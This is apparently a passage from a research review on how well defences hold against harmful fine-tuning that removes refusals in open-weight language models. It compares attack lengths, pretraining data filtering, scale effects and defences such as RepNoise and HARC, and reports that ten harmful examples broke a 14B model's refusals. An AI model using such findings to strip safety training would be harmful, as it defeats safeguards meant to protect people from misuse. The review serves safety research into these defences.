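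Step counts from different papers are a poor guide to which defence is stronger, because the number of harmful examples per step varies. PATCHER's attack ran for 2,000 steps with four examples per step, a fifth of them harmful, so its model was trained on a harmful example about 1,600 times. Zloczower and colleagues' attack ran for 3,375 steps, but the models in the 72 runs were trained on a harmful example 27,000 times. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) collects the longest attacks in earlier studies that tried to recover hazardous biology knowledge, and warns that models, data and batch sizes all differ. It also lists how long each test ran, not how much training the attack needed to succeed.

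*Deep Ignorance* instead filters hazardous material out of the pretraining data. Its models appear to resist more harmful fine-tuning than earlier studies had tested. Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker can cancel a slowdown by enlarging the model, and they conclude that lasting protection will need methods that do more than slow the optimiser. The *Deep Ignorance* result fits that conclusion. However, filtering only helps with harms that depend on specialised knowledge, and it does not make refusals harder to remove.

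### Larger and newer models

Nearly all these results come from models of at most 8 billion parameters, and the evidence on larger models concerns ordinary safety training. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ten harmful examples were enough to break the refusals of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, much as they did in smaller models, and concludes that "scale alone does not prevent" the loss of refusals.

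The undefended 32- and 70-billion-parameter models that Hossain and colleagues tested also ended somewhat more harmful than their smaller versions after direct harmful fine-tuning. The difference disappeared with a jailbreak-style attack, where the harmfulness scores were 0.88 for Qwen3-32B and 0.89 for Qwen3-8B. Harmfulness didn't change steadily with size among the smaller models either. Using scores from a locally run judge, average harmfulness after malicious attacks was 0.74, 0.78 and 0.76 for the safety-trained Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

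These figures don't show whether elasticity grows with model size, because Ji and colleagues' claim is about how fast a model loses its safety training. A larger and a smaller model can end at the same level of harm even if one reached it after much less training. Testing the claim would require curves like those from the 72 runs for several sizes of one model family, with measurements early enough to capture the rise in harm.

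Defended models have been tested much less at large sizes. The largest one in a fine-tuning attack among the studies discussed here seems to be the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 used to test RepNoise. Chua and colleagues applied HARC to larger models, and it cut average harmfulness under jailbreak prompts from 0.618 to 0.064 on Llama-3.1-70B and from 0.523 to 0.148 on Qwen-2.5-72B. But they ran the fine-tuning attack only on the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

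The newest models in these fine-tuning tests belong to the Qwen3 family, which Alibaba released in 2025. There seems to be no published test of whether recovery training, or any other form of deeper alignment, slows harmful fine-tuning in the largest open-weight models of 2026.
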